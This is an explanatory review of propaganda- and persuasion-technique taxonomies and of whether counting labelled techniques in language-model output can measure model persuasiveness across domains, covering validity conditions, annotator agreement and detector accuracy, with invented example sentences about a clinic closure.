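# Propaganda-technique taxonomies as a measure of how persuasive language models are across domains

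## What does it mean to score persuasion by technique?

A propaganda-technique taxonomy lists and defines rhetorical devices such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. Disinformation researchers use these taxonomies to annotate news articles. An annotator marks each stretch of words that uses a device, called a span, and labels it with the device's name. A detector does this automatically, and may be either a classifier trained on human labels or a language model given a prompt. Labels are easy to count, and researchers have begun to count them in text written by language models. Whether these counts measure how persuasive the models are, on health and finance as well as politics, depends on what "persuasive" means and on several properties of the labels.

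### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion is influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, whether by fair or unfair means. Some theorists count threats as persuasion, while others count only appeals to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition between these two, which includes any influence on belief or action that the target could in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. A later Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), builds on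 the same division.

Philosophers have not settled what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Defining it as covert influence is a problem because nagging and guilt trips are hardly hidden from their target. For the study of text, a workable definition is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation is still hard to separate from other persuasion in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Technique labels do not separate them either. An annotator can mark an appeal to fear in both a baseless scare and a justified flood warning, because the usual definition depends on instilling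 anxiety, whether or not the danger is real.

Propaganda is deliberate persuasion that serves an agenda, usually aimed at a large audience. The word comes from the Catholic Church's missionary work in the 17th century and became pejorative later. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) starts from a 1938 definition by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, under which propaganda is expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions of other individuals or groups". It has two elements, the attempt to influence and the purpose behind it. Unlike disinformation, which is false and intended to harm, propaganda can be true, and its aims can be harmless or even good.

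Purpose is hard to judge from a text alone. According to the survey, researchers can find rhetorical techniques in the words themselves, but identifying intent takes evidence from outside the text, such as coordination among the accounts that spread a message. Because technique labels don't record purpose, they can be used on a language model's output, where it is often unclear whose intent one would look for.

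### Technique use and persuasive effect

Technique use is how often, and in what mix, labelled techniques occur in a text, which annotators can measure without testing readers. Persuasive effect is the change in belief or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a control group. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites an experiment in which 43.5% of participants agreed with a thesis after reading propaganda by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, compared with 24.4% of a control group, an effect of about 19 percentage points. The paper's own study of how language models persuade examines which techniques appear in their output and does not test whether anyone changes their mind. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative cues "propensity" and the change in participants "efficacy", and report that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

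An invented passage about a clinic shows how labels become a score. The technique definitions come from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a set of news articles that professional annotators labeled for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019). Loaded language is wording with strong emotional implications. Name-calling gives its target a label that the audience fears, hates or finds undesirable (or, less often, loves). An appeal to fear builds support for an idea by making the audience anxious about the alternative.

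| Sentence | Labelled span | Technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The council votes on Tuesday on closing the Mill Lane clinic. | none | none |
| 2. This heartless plan would send patients to a hospital nineteen miles away. | "heartless" | Loaded language |
| 3. If it passes, somebody's child will die in the back of an ambulance. | whole sentence | Appeal to fear |
| 4. The bean-counters behind it have shamefully ignored the nurses. | "bean-counters"; "shamefully" | Name-calling; loaded language |
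| 5. The clinic treated 4,100 people last year. | none | none |
| 6. Lose it, and the next flu season will overwhelm this town. | whole sentence | Appeal to fear |

There are five labelled spans, three distinct techniques and four sentences with at least one span. An evaluator could report any of these:

- labels per sentence: 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83
- distinct techniques: 3
- share of sentences affected: 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

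The corpus contains 7,485 labels in 21,230 sentences, or 0.35 per sentence. The clinic passage has more than twice as many labels per sentence, even though the corpus comes mostly from outlets with a reputation for propaganda.

The scores respond differently to the same edit. Deleting "shamefully" lowers labels per sentence to 0.67 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Replacing "bean-counters" with "officials" instead also lowers labels per sentence to 0.67, but it reduces the number of distinct techniques to two, while the share of sentences affected stays at 67%. Adding six sentences about opening hours would halve both labels per sentence and the share of sentences affected, even though every emotive word would remain. The choice of score can also change how texts rank. A second six-sentence passage with one loaded adjective in each sentence would have 1.0 labels per sentence and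 100% of sentences affected. It would score higher than the clinic passage on both measures but lower on distinct techniques, with one against three.

Evaluators cannot use arithmetic to decide which rule to use for combining counts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on measuring the behaviour of generative AI, treat this rule as part of the measuring instrument, which researchers have to justify like any other part. Using a plain sum means assuming that the word "shamefully" carries as much weight as a description of a child dying in an ambulance. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, the calculation includes no data from readers.

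### Why evaluators want such a score

The obvious reason to score persuasion by technique is that it takes less work than measuring its effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 participants to measure changes in belief and behaviour in three domains and three countries. Labelling techniques by hand also takes time, and annotating the 451 articles of the Propaganda Techniques Corpus took 395 hours, or close to an hour per article. But the labelling only has to be done once, and a trained detector can then score new text with very little effort. Jose and colleagues ran theirs over articles that three language models had written from a thousand thesis statements.

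Technique labels also show what a verdict is based on. A developer can check a highlighted span and dispute the technique named beside it, whereas a verdict that an article is "78% persuasive" gives them nothing to inspect. This was part of the original motive for labelling spans. The paper introducing the 2019 corpus criticised existing propaganda detectors because they could not explain their verdicts, and presented technique labels as a possible way to help readers learn to spot the devices too.

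Another advantage of scoring by technique is that it needs no human subjects. Researchers cannot ethically persuade people to make a ruinous investment to test whether a model can do it, so experiments on harmful persuasion use small or simulated stakes. Labelling the techniques in a model's text puts no reader at risk, and evaluators can do it before a company releases the model, when they cannot yet observe the public's reaction. If technique use turned out to track persuasive effect closely, evaluators could do without many of the experiments.

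### Four conditions

Persuasiveness, like a personality trait, can't be observed directly, so a measure of it needs what psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. For a technique score meant to measure persuasiveness across domains, construct validity requires four conditions: the labels must be reliable, they must cover what models do, the score must predict persuasive effect, and it must mean the same thing in every domain.

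Reliability is the degree to which different annotators, or repeated runs of a detector, give the same text the same labels. If one annotator finds five spans in the clinic passage and another finds two, the score depends on the annotator. Raw percentage agreement overstates reliability because two people will agree on some labels by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with two annotators, so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of annotators. Gamma suits span labelling because it accounts for both where each annotator drew the span and which technique they named.

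The usual score for detectors is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances precision (the share of the detector's labels that are right) against recall (the share of the right labels that it found). A detector that marked four spans in the clinic passage, three of them correctly, would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one, while micro-F1 pools all the labels. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.24 and a micro-F1 of 0.42 for a classifier of 23 techniques tested in nine languages. Such a gap typically appears when a detector performs much better on common techniques than on rare ones.

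The second condition, content coverage, is that the list includes the ways in which models actually try to persuade. Even a perfectly reliable score can leave out most of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that benchmarks can reproduce the same number while systematically under-covering their target. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) contrasts covering the full scope of a concept with covering "only an easily measurable subset", and technique lists run that risk. The 2019 corpus left out card stacking, the selective presentation of favourable facts, because an annotator would have to consult outside sources to catch it. Jose and colleagues narrowed the corpus's eighteen techniques to the six most frequent, then dropped one of those, doubt, on which their detector agreed poorly with people. The remaining five account for 68% of the labels in the corpus, but that figure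 describes what news writers did and doesn't indicate what share of a language model's methods the five would catch.

Wallach and colleagues describe a related case. Suppose an evaluator measures how much a model's output demeans social groups by counting linguistic patterns, such as comparisons of people to animals or diseases. This is almost the same procedure as counting propaganda techniques. Members of those groups might object that the list omits a pattern, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Even perfect agreement among annotators about the animal comparisons would not have revealed that omission.

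Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts the outcome it stands in for, in this case persuasive effect. One could test it by showing each of a few hundred messages with different technique scores to a random group of readers, then comparing the readers' beliefs with those of a control group. If the high-scoring messages changed beliefs more, the score would have some criterion validity, at least for those readers and topics. Testing a single message would show little, because it could persuade readers for reasons the score doesn't measure. The clinic passage might well change minds in the town, but the reason might be sentence 5, which mentions 4,100 patients and has no technique label.

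The condition most peculiar to comparisons across domains is measurement invariance. As *Lost in Translation* (2026) puts the principle, scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if the test measures the same thing in both. Psychometricians write the idea as a simple equation, here adapted to techniques:

observed score = *a* + *b* × persuasiveness + noise

The baseline *a* is the score a text with no persuasive force would get in a given domain, and *b* is how steeply the score climbs as persuasiveness rises. Full invariance requires *a*, *b* and the distribution of the noise to be the same in every domain. Oncologists call tumours "aggressive" and bond traders call assets "junk" or "toxic", and a detector trained on political news may mark all of these as loaded language. The baseline in those fields would then be higher, and a cancer leaflet could score higher than a campaign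 speech even if it persuaded no one. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) also describes a weaker form of invariance, which holds *b* fixed across domains and lets the baseline vary. An evaluator could then compare the gap between two models on health with their gap on finance, but could not say that a model is more persuasive on health than on finance.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that scores computed from text tend to mix the intended quantity with topic, style and length. Its formal result concerns embeddings, the numerical representations of text that a model learns without labels, and does not carry over directly to counts of human-defined techniques. The practical concern still applies to those counts, as the earlier example of six sentences about opening hours suggested, and domains differ in topic, style and length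 all at once.

The number of conditions an evaluator must meet depends on the claim. Reporting that one model's articles contain more loaded language than another's requires little more than reliable labels. Claiming that the first model is more persuasive about elections also requires coverage and criterion validity. Ranking models across elections, vaccines and pensions requires all four conditions.

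### What "validated" usually means

Researchers in this field often describe a detector as validated, usually after showing that its labels agree with human labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which researchers had used language models to measure social concepts, mostly by labelling text, for papers in eight leading journals. In more than three-quarters of the tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with reference labels. They reported no validation for eight tasks, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind of validation evidence. Desai and colleagues classify comparison with reference labels as convergent validity. With technique labels, though, the reference is a set of human annotations of the same techniques, so the comparison is closer to a test of reliability: it mostly shows that the detector and the annotators apply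 the list alike.

Wallach and colleagues call checking against labelled data alone a "very narrow definition of validity", and add that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another. Akbulut and colleagues acted on the second point. They had checked their automated judge of manipulative cues only on conversations about public policy, so they reported cue counts for public policy but not for finance or health. More papers call their instruments "validated" than limit their results in this way. Jose and colleagues checked their detectors against three expert annotators and describe them as "scalable proxies for human judgment". That description is fair for judging whether a passage contains name-calling, but nobody asked the annotators whether the passage would change a reader's mind.

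## Which propaganda taxonomies exist, and how were they built?

The techniques that Jose and colleagues counted in model-written articles come from a series of lists that goes back to the 1930s. Researchers have revised the list several times since 2019, often for practical reasons. Some techniques were too rare to train a classifier on, and researchers needed labels for the pictures in memes as well as the words.

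### From seven devices to eighteen techniques

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis was founded in the United States in 1937 to teach the public to recognise propaganda. Its staff described seven devices: name-calling, glittering generalities (vague, virtuous-sounding words), transfer (borrowing the prestige of something respected, such as a flag or a church), testimonial, plain folks (posing as an ordinary person), card stacking and bandwagon. The Institute's 1939 book *The Fine Art of Propaganda* illustrated them with the radio talks of Father Charles Coughlin, an American Catholic priest. Its teaching materials marked parts of a speech with an icon for the device in use, much as annotators now mark spans of text. Critics objected that many messages fitted more than one device and that the scheme ignored differences among audience members.

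Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, quote the 1939 definition of name-calling as giving an idea a bad label and so condemning it "without examining the evidence". The definition in the 2019 Propaganda Techniques Corpus doesn't include the condition about evidence, so annotators can apply it without asking whether the writer weighed any. This makes labelling easier, but it also means that harsh labels count as name-calling even when the writer had good grounds for using them.

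For the 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues drew on the seven devices, at least 24 techniques in Anthony Weston's *A Rulebook for Arguments* and 69 in a Wikipedia article. They found that the lists differ mainly because some writers omit techniques or define one so broadly that it covers another. They kept 18 techniques that occur in journalism and that an annotator can recognise without outside sources, which ruled out card stacking. Name-calling and bandwagon kept their names, and testimonial became part of appeal to authority. Glittering generalities, transfer and plain folks got no label of their own.

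The annotators worked from a flowchart that first separated logical fallacies from appeals to emotion. The team used professional annotators because the average annotator in preliminary experiments was unlikely to recognise propaganda that agreed with her own beliefs.

### Merging, restoring and splitting

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language-analysis task and test them on the same data. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) reduced the eighteen techniques to fourteen because competitors would have had too few examples of the rarest ones. The 2019 corpus contained only 15 examples of straw man and 17 each of bandwagon and obfuscation. The organisers merged straw man, red herring and whataboutism because all three divert attention from the actual argument. They also merged bandwagon with reductio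 ad Hitlerum (discrediting an idea by linking it to people the audience hates) because both judge an idea by who supports it. They dropped obfuscation because it did not fit easily with any other technique.

The annotators used all eighteen labels, and the organisers later merged them into fourteen. Merging gives a classifier more examples per label, but a score based on the fourteen labels cannot show whether a writer distorted an opponent's view or changed the subject.

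In *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) restored all eighteen techniques for a corpus of memes, which they defined as photographs with a short text on top. They added smears and glittering generalities, plus transfer and appeal to strong emotions for images only. These additions revived two of the Institute's devices from eighty years earlier, glittering generalities and transfer. The images made a large difference to the labels. For example, annotators found smears in 263 memes when they saw only the text and in 602 when they saw the whole meme.

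Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues built the 23-technique version for news in several languages (*Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, 2023). They grouped the techniques into six families and renamed several of the original eighteen. Bandwagon became appeal to popularity, thought-terminating cliché became conversation killer, and reductio ad Hitlerum became guilt by association, which makes it clearer that the hated group need not be the Nazis.

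The older definition of whataboutism covered both accusing an opponent of hypocrisy and distracting from the topic, so Piskorski and colleagues moved the accusation to appeal to hypocrisy, one of the five extra labels. Questioning the reputation corresponds to smears in the meme list, and appeal to values resembles glittering generalities in the same list. The other two, consequential oversimplification (better known as the slippery slope) and appeal to time, have no counterpart in either earlier list.

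The most recent extension, for a 2025 competition on Slavic languages, has 25 techniques. Its guide, *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, adds false equivalence to the simplification family and appeal to pity to the distraction family. False equivalence treats very different cases as equal because they share one feature. Appeal to pity substitutes sympathy or guilt for evidence. The guide cites a website about logical fallacies for both, but doesn't explain why they were added to the earlier 23 techniques.

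### The 23 techniques

The definitions below condense those of Piskorski and colleagues. The examples are invented and return to the closure of the Mill Lane clinic.

| Family | Technique | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on reputation | Name-calling or labelling | Attaches a loaded label, usually an insulting one | "the bean-counters on the council" |
| | Guilt by association | Links the target to something the audience detests | "Dictators close hospitals too." |
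| | Casting doubt | Questions the target's credibility or competence | "Has she ever run so much as a first-aid tent?" |
| | Appeal to hypocrisy | Accuses the target of inconsistency | "He marched to save the clinic in his own village." |
| | Questioning the reputation | Makes strong negative claims about the target's character | "He has lied to this town for years." |
| Justification | Flag-waving | Appeals to a group's pride or its benefit | "Mill Lane people look after their own." |
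| | Appeal to authority | Supports a claim by naming an authority as its source | "The bishop says the clinic must stay, so it must." |
| | Appeal to popularity | Supports a claim by saying that everybody agrees | "The whole town is against this." |
| | Appeal to values | Links an idea to values the audience holds | "Fairness demands that we keep it open." |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Uses the audience's fear or repulsion | "Somebody's child will die in the back of an ambulance." |
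| Distraction | Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of the opponent's view | "So the sick should fend for themselves? That's monstrous." |
| | Red herring | Introduces an irrelevant topic | "Never mind the clinic's budget. Look at the roads." |
| | Whataboutism | Answers criticism with a counter-accusation on another matter | "What about the money you wasted on the stadium?" |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification | Gives one cause where there are several | "One greedy accountant did this." |
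| | False dilemma or no choice | Presents two options, or only one, where there are more | "Either the clinic stays or the town dies." |
| | Consequential oversimplification | Predicts an unlikely chain of consequences | "First the clinic, then the school, then the town." |
| Call | Slogan | Uses a brief, striking phrase | "Hands off Mill Lane!" |
| | Conversation killer | Uses a phrase that discourages further thought | "It is what it is." |
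| | Appeal to time | Argues that the moment for action has come | "Now is the time to act." |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional implications | "this heartless plan" |
| | Obfuscation, vagueness or confusion | Uses deliberately unclear words | "We are reshaping the local offer." |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is | "the worst decision in the county's history" |
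| | Repetition | Repeats a phrase in the hope that it will persuade | "They knew in March. They knew in May. They knew." |

Some boundaries between techniques are blurred. Piskorski and colleagues created a separate label for charging an opponent with hypocrisy, but their short definition of whataboutism still mentions it. The Slavic guide separates the two by topic. A double standard on the same or a closely related matter is an appeal to hypocrisy, while an accusation about something irrelevant is whataboutism.

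The families also overlap. The annotation guidelines, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), place five of the families under the broader heading "attack on the argument". But the corpus paper describes two of those five, call and manipulative wording, as not being arguments.

A stretch of text can also carry several labels, one inside another. In the 2023 corpus, loaded language most often sits inside name-calling, and consequential oversimplification often contains an appeal to fear. A score that adds up labels therefore counts some words twice. Questioning the reputation and casting doubt overlapped so often that Piskorski and colleagues suspected the two are hard to tell apart.

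Some labels, including appeal to fear, apply whether or not the writer is right. Appeal to authority covers citing a genuine expert as well as a bogus one, provided the tone relies on the expert's authority. The Slavic guide calls only the bogus kind a fallacy but puts both under the same label. It also labels attacks on someone's reputation as a technique whether or not they are true.

### What the annotators read

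| Taxonomy | Texts | Unit of labelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 techniques, 2019 | 451 English news articles | Span, with a separate sentence-level task |
| 14 techniques, 2020 | 536 English news articles from the same outlets, 90 of them new | Span |
| 22 techniques, 2021 | 950 English memes from 26 public Facebook groups on politics, vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality | Span in the text; whole meme for text and image together |
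| 23 techniques, 2023 | 1,612 news articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian | Span; paragraph in the SemEval competition |
| 25 techniques, 2025 | Parliamentary debates and social-media posts in Slavic languages | Text fragment |

The 2019 corpus is narrow for its size. It contains 451 articles from 49 outlets, but 372 of them come from the 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, classed as propagandistic. Three of those 13, Freedom Outpost, Frontpage Magazine and shtfplan.com, supplied 244 articles, or 54% of the corpus. The articles date from mid-2017 to early 2019, and many of the examples given with the definitions concern Donald Trump or disputes within the Catholic Church.

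For the English part of the 2023 corpus, Piskorski and colleagues reused those 536 articles from SemEval-2020, with slightly modified labels. They collected new articles only in the other five languages. The new articles date from 2020 to mid-2022 and come from mainstream and "alternative" media. Of these, 414 are about the war between Russia and Ukraine, 126 about COVID-19, 96 about climate change, 77 about migration and 37 about abortion. The remaining 325 are labelled "other", and there is no finance category. About seven in ten articles in the whole corpus are opinion pieces.

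The guidelines state a preference for "highly polarised content rich in persuasion techniques". Selecting such content is a sensible way to gather examples for a classifier, but the resulting corpora cannot show how often the techniques occur in ordinary news. Piskorski and colleagues caution that their dataset does not represent the media of any country.

Label density also varies by language within the 2023 corpus. The English articles have about 19 labels per thousand words, compared with 26 in Polish, 48 in French and 49 in German. French and German journalists may use more rhetoric, but the English articles also came from different outlets and years, and their original annotators had followed an earlier set of instructions. Evaluators can't separate these causes using the corpus, so if they used its averages as a benchmark for model output, they would have to decide which language's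 average to trust.

The number of labels also depends on the unit of text being labelled. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) describes the first competition to use the eighteen techniques. In one task, competitors decided only whether a sentence contained propaganda, and in another they had to find each fragment and identify its technique. In the SemEval-2023 competition, they identified the techniques in each paragraph. The six-sentence clinic passage has five labels if annotators mark spans, but three if they label it as a single paragraph, because loaded language and appeal to fear each occur twice. The same happens on a larger scale with the memes, where annotators marked 761 spans of loaded language in 489 memes.

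### A few techniques supply most of the labels

In the SemEval-2023 training data, loaded language makes up about 22% of the labels, name-calling 16% and doubt 13%, while many techniques fall below 2%. The 2019 corpus is more lopsided, with loaded language making up 34% of its 7,485 labels and name-calling 17%, together just over half. Its eight rarest techniques, from the black-and-white fallacy down to the straw man, make up 6% combined. Repetition ranks third partly because the annotators marked the original phrase as well as each repeat.

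The same skew appears in memes, where loaded language, name-calling and smears make up 68% of the labelled spans. It also appears in *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), which uses the 23 techniques and contains about 48,000 sentences and posts in Arabic and English, many of them about politics and the Israeli–Palestinian war. The three most frequent techniques cover 94.8% of the propagandistic items in Arabic and 67.0% of those in English.

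A score that counts every label equally therefore mostly counts emotive words and insults. The imbalance comes partly from how the annotators drew the spans. In the 2019 corpus, loaded-language spans average 24 characters and doubt spans average 123. Doubt has less than a quarter as many labels as loaded language, but multiplying the number of labels by these averages shows that it covers more text, about 69,000 characters against 60,000. Ranking techniques by the share of text they cover would put doubt first.

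### What the lists were for

The 2019 team wanted to flag propaganda in the news and explain to readers why a system had flagged it. Piskorski and colleagues suggested that their classifier could pick out paragraphs for a human analyst to review. The European Commission's research centre, which published the guidelines, was exploring adding automatic labels to its news-monitoring system. These uses all require labels that identify a kind of rhetoric, and a reader can benefit from the warning whether or not the rhetoric persuades anyone.

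The stated aims later became broader. SemEval's invitation to the 2023 competition described the goal as helping "to understand what makes a text persuasive", and the term "propaganda techniques" gave way to "persuasion techniques". Dimitrov and colleagues listed the 2020 competition under the newer term, although its title had used "propaganda". According to the guidelines, persuasion and propaganda differ in their goals and techniques, but most of the 2019 techniques remained on the renamed list. The new name makes a label count sound like a measure of persuasiveness, but the researchers had not collected any new evidence about readers.

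The definitions came from books and essays about rhetoric. For the 2019 list, Da San Martino and colleagues cited a master's thesis on brainwashing in a self-improvement course for thought-terminating clichés, a paper on translating advertising slogans for slogans, and a law review article for reductio ad Hitlerum.

When building the taxonomies, none of the teams tested whether a technique persuades readers. They checked how much annotators agreed and how well classifiers reproduced the labels, and in 2020 they merged or dropped some techniques for being rare. A very persuasive technique that appeared only 17 times in the corpus could have been dropped, as obfuscation was.

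## How reliably can people and classifiers apply the labels?

Researchers use human labels both to train classifiers and to test them, so disagreement between annotators affects both steps. It also matters when people score a model's output by hand instead of using a classifier.

### Agreement between annotators

Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement on the 2019 corpus with gamma. Suppose one annotator marks "heartless" in the clinic passage as loaded language, while another marks "this heartless plan" as name-calling. To calculate gamma, a researcher pairs up the two annotators' spans as well as possible, then adds a cost for each mismatch in position or label and for each span that only one of them marked. The total is the observed disorder. The researcher compares it with the disorder that randomly placed labels would produce:

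gamma = 1 − (observed disorder ÷ expected disorder)

Identical annotations give 1, and annotations no better than chance give 0. Gamma also copes with overlapping labels from the same annotator.

In a pilot, four annotators labelled the same six articles, and their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.31. Da San Martino and colleagues thought this was low, even though gamma tends to give pessimistic values, so they divided the work into two stages. Two teams of three each took half the articles. In each team, two annotators first labelled every article independently, then met a consolidator to discuss every instance and settle the final labels. In the independent stage, gamma was 0.24 for one pair and 0.28 for the other.

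The figures after consolidation are much higher, from 0.39 to 0.74, but they compare each annotator with final labels that the annotator helped decide. They don't show that two people working separately would now produce the same labels. The range of 0.24 to 0.28 is the better guide for an evaluator who plans to give each text to one new annotator.

Annotators disagreed mostly about whether a passage contained any technique at all. When Da San Martino and colleagues ignored the technique names and compared only the spans, gamma rose only slightly, to 0.30 and 0.34. In the first stage, just one annotator spotted 11,122 of the instances, and 5,921 of these (53%) were kept in the final labels. The corpus has 7,485 labels in total, which suggests that most were initially spotted by only one annotator each. The share kept ranged from 31% for one annotator to 70% for another. The number of techniques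 found in an article therefore depends on how many people read it and whether they discuss their labels afterwards.

Later projects had similar trouble. For the 2023 corpus of 23 techniques, Piskorski and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.34 before curators corrected the labels, roughly half the usual threshold of 0.667. In India, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) had nine annotators label 1,266 news articles with 20 techniques for *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*. The average agreement between pairs was an F1 score of 0.63 for overlapping spans, which isn't corrected for chance and so can't be compared with a gamma or an alpha. The score is based on only 46 spans in 20 articles, and Afroz and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous cases, which probably lowered it.

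*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques its annotators found difficult: whataboutism, red herring, straw man, false equivalence, both kinds of oversimplification, and obfuscation. To recognise a straw man, an annotator has to remember what the opponent actually said, perhaps several pages earlier. To recognise causal oversimplification, they have to know what the other causes might be. Loaded language is easier to recognise because the evidence is in the word itself.

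### Do a model's suggestions make annotators more reliable?

In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj et al., 2025), three annotators labelled 355 English tweets from a dataset on Russian propaganda. For each tweet, each annotator chose the most important technique from the fourteen used in SemEval-2020. Alpha was only 0.12, and all three chose the same technique for 7.6% of the tweets. Many tweets contained several techniques, so the annotators could recognise the same ones and still disagree about which mattered most.

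The team had also sorted the fourteen techniques into three groups: emotional appeals, simplification and distortion, and manipulation of trust and authority. At least two annotators chose the same group for 88% of the tweets, but alpha was only 0.21 because so much agreement would be expected by chance. If three people picked at random from three equally likely groups, at least two would match 78% of the time.

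For a second round, Sahitaj and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B mark spans in the tweets and name a technique for each span. The annotators saw these suggestions and again chose one technique for each whole tweet. Alpha rose to 0.59 for the fourteen techniques and 0.61 for the three groups. The average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41.

Some of this improvement could be real. Missed spans caused much of the disagreement in the 2019 corpus, and highlighting draws all three annotators to the same words. But annotators who see the same suggestions may also agree because they follow them, which is called anchoring. Sahitaj and colleagues tried to limit anchoring by hiding the technique that the model had chosen for the tweet as a whole, but the annotators could often have guessed it. In tweets with at least three marked spans, the hidden technique matched the one on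 the first span 77% of the time. The annotators' majority choice agreed with the hidden technique at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which either anchoring or good suggestions would produce.

The two rounds also differed in ways unrelated to the suggestions. The first used a random sample of tweets, while the second sampled tweets as evenly as possible across the techniques the model had predicted. Sampling evenly changes the balance of labels, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, includes label imbalance among the factors researchers should consider when choosing a measure. Sahitaj and colleagues also replaced their most experienced annotator with a newcomer for the second round, while the other two had already practised on the first.

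A better test would use the same tweets throughout and randomly give annotators correct suggestions, wrong suggestions or none. If they often accepted the wrong ones, much of the agreement would come from the model. Without such a test, the 0.59 shows only how well people agree when they share an assistant. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely on the assistant too much. This would be especially worrying if the assistant belonged to the same family as the model being evaluated, because its blind spots could then pass into the human labels.

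### Classifiers trained on the labels

The best-known accuracy figure in this field is an F1 of 0.62, from the SemEval-2020 competition, which Da San Martino and colleagues split into two tasks. The 0.62 comes from the task in which the organisers supplied the spans containing propaganda and teams only had to name the technique. In the other task, teams had to find the spans themselves, and the best system scored 0.52. The 0.62 is also micro-averaged, so it mostly reflects performance on common techniques such as loaded language.

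An evaluator with a new text has no marked spans, so they need a detector that both finds the spans and names their techniques. Afroz and colleagues tested two of the competition's leading systems this way on the same corpus, giving partial credit for overlapping spans and averaging over the techniques. The winner of the span-finding task scored 0.09, and the runner-up in the naming task scored 0.17. Their own fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter language model scored 0.24. The same model scored 0.41 when they trained and tested it on the Indian articles, so a detector's accuracy on one corpus doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

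A classifier's score can drop even when the new articles come from the same outlets. One SemEval-2020 team ranked first at finding propaganda spans in the 75 development articles, with an F1 of 0.53, but 25th on the 90 test articles, with an F1 of 0.36. Teams could submit to the development set as often as they liked, and the organisers suspected that some had tuned their systems too closely to it.

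*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* describes a 23-technique classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.24. Three of its nine test languages were absent from its training data. The classifier is part of a browser plug-in with more than 140,000 users, many of them journalists and fact-checkers. Another classifier in the plug-in, which identifies how an article frames its topic, has a macro-F1 of 0.60.

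The plug-in highlights sentences in which the classifier detects a technique, and users can move a slider to set how confident the classifier must be. This is convenient for a journalist deciding which sentences to examine, but it also means that any count of techniques depends on the slider setting.

### Language models as annotators

Prompting a general-purpose language model requires no training data. Jose and Greenstadt asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find six techniques in the 2019 corpus, using several styles of prompt. The best macro-F1 was 0.16, from GPT-4. They compare this with 0.67 for a trained classifier from SemEval-2020, but the comparison is probably unfair to the language models because the classifier seems to have been given the spans. Its scores of 0.80 for loaded language and 0.74 for name-calling are close to the same team's results in the naming task, where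 the spans are supplied. A different trained classifier, from the team that built the corpus, had to find the spans itself and scored 0.14, about the same as GPT-4.

Prompted models tend to apply far too many labels. *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent* (Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on passages in several Slavic languages, asking about each of 25 techniques in turn. The model's recall was 0.78, but its precision was only 0.15, so about 85 of every 100 labels it applied were wrong. Fine-tuning on human-labeled examples raised precision to 0.38 but lowered recall to 0.26.

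The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1-mini has a better F1 than the prompted version, but neither could be trusted to count techniques. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of labels a detector assigns for each label in the human reference. If the reported figures pool all the techniques, the prompted version assigned about 5.2 labels for each human label, and the fine-tuned version about 0.7. Switching from the prompted version to the fine-tuned one would then lower the measured number of techniques by 87% in the same texts.

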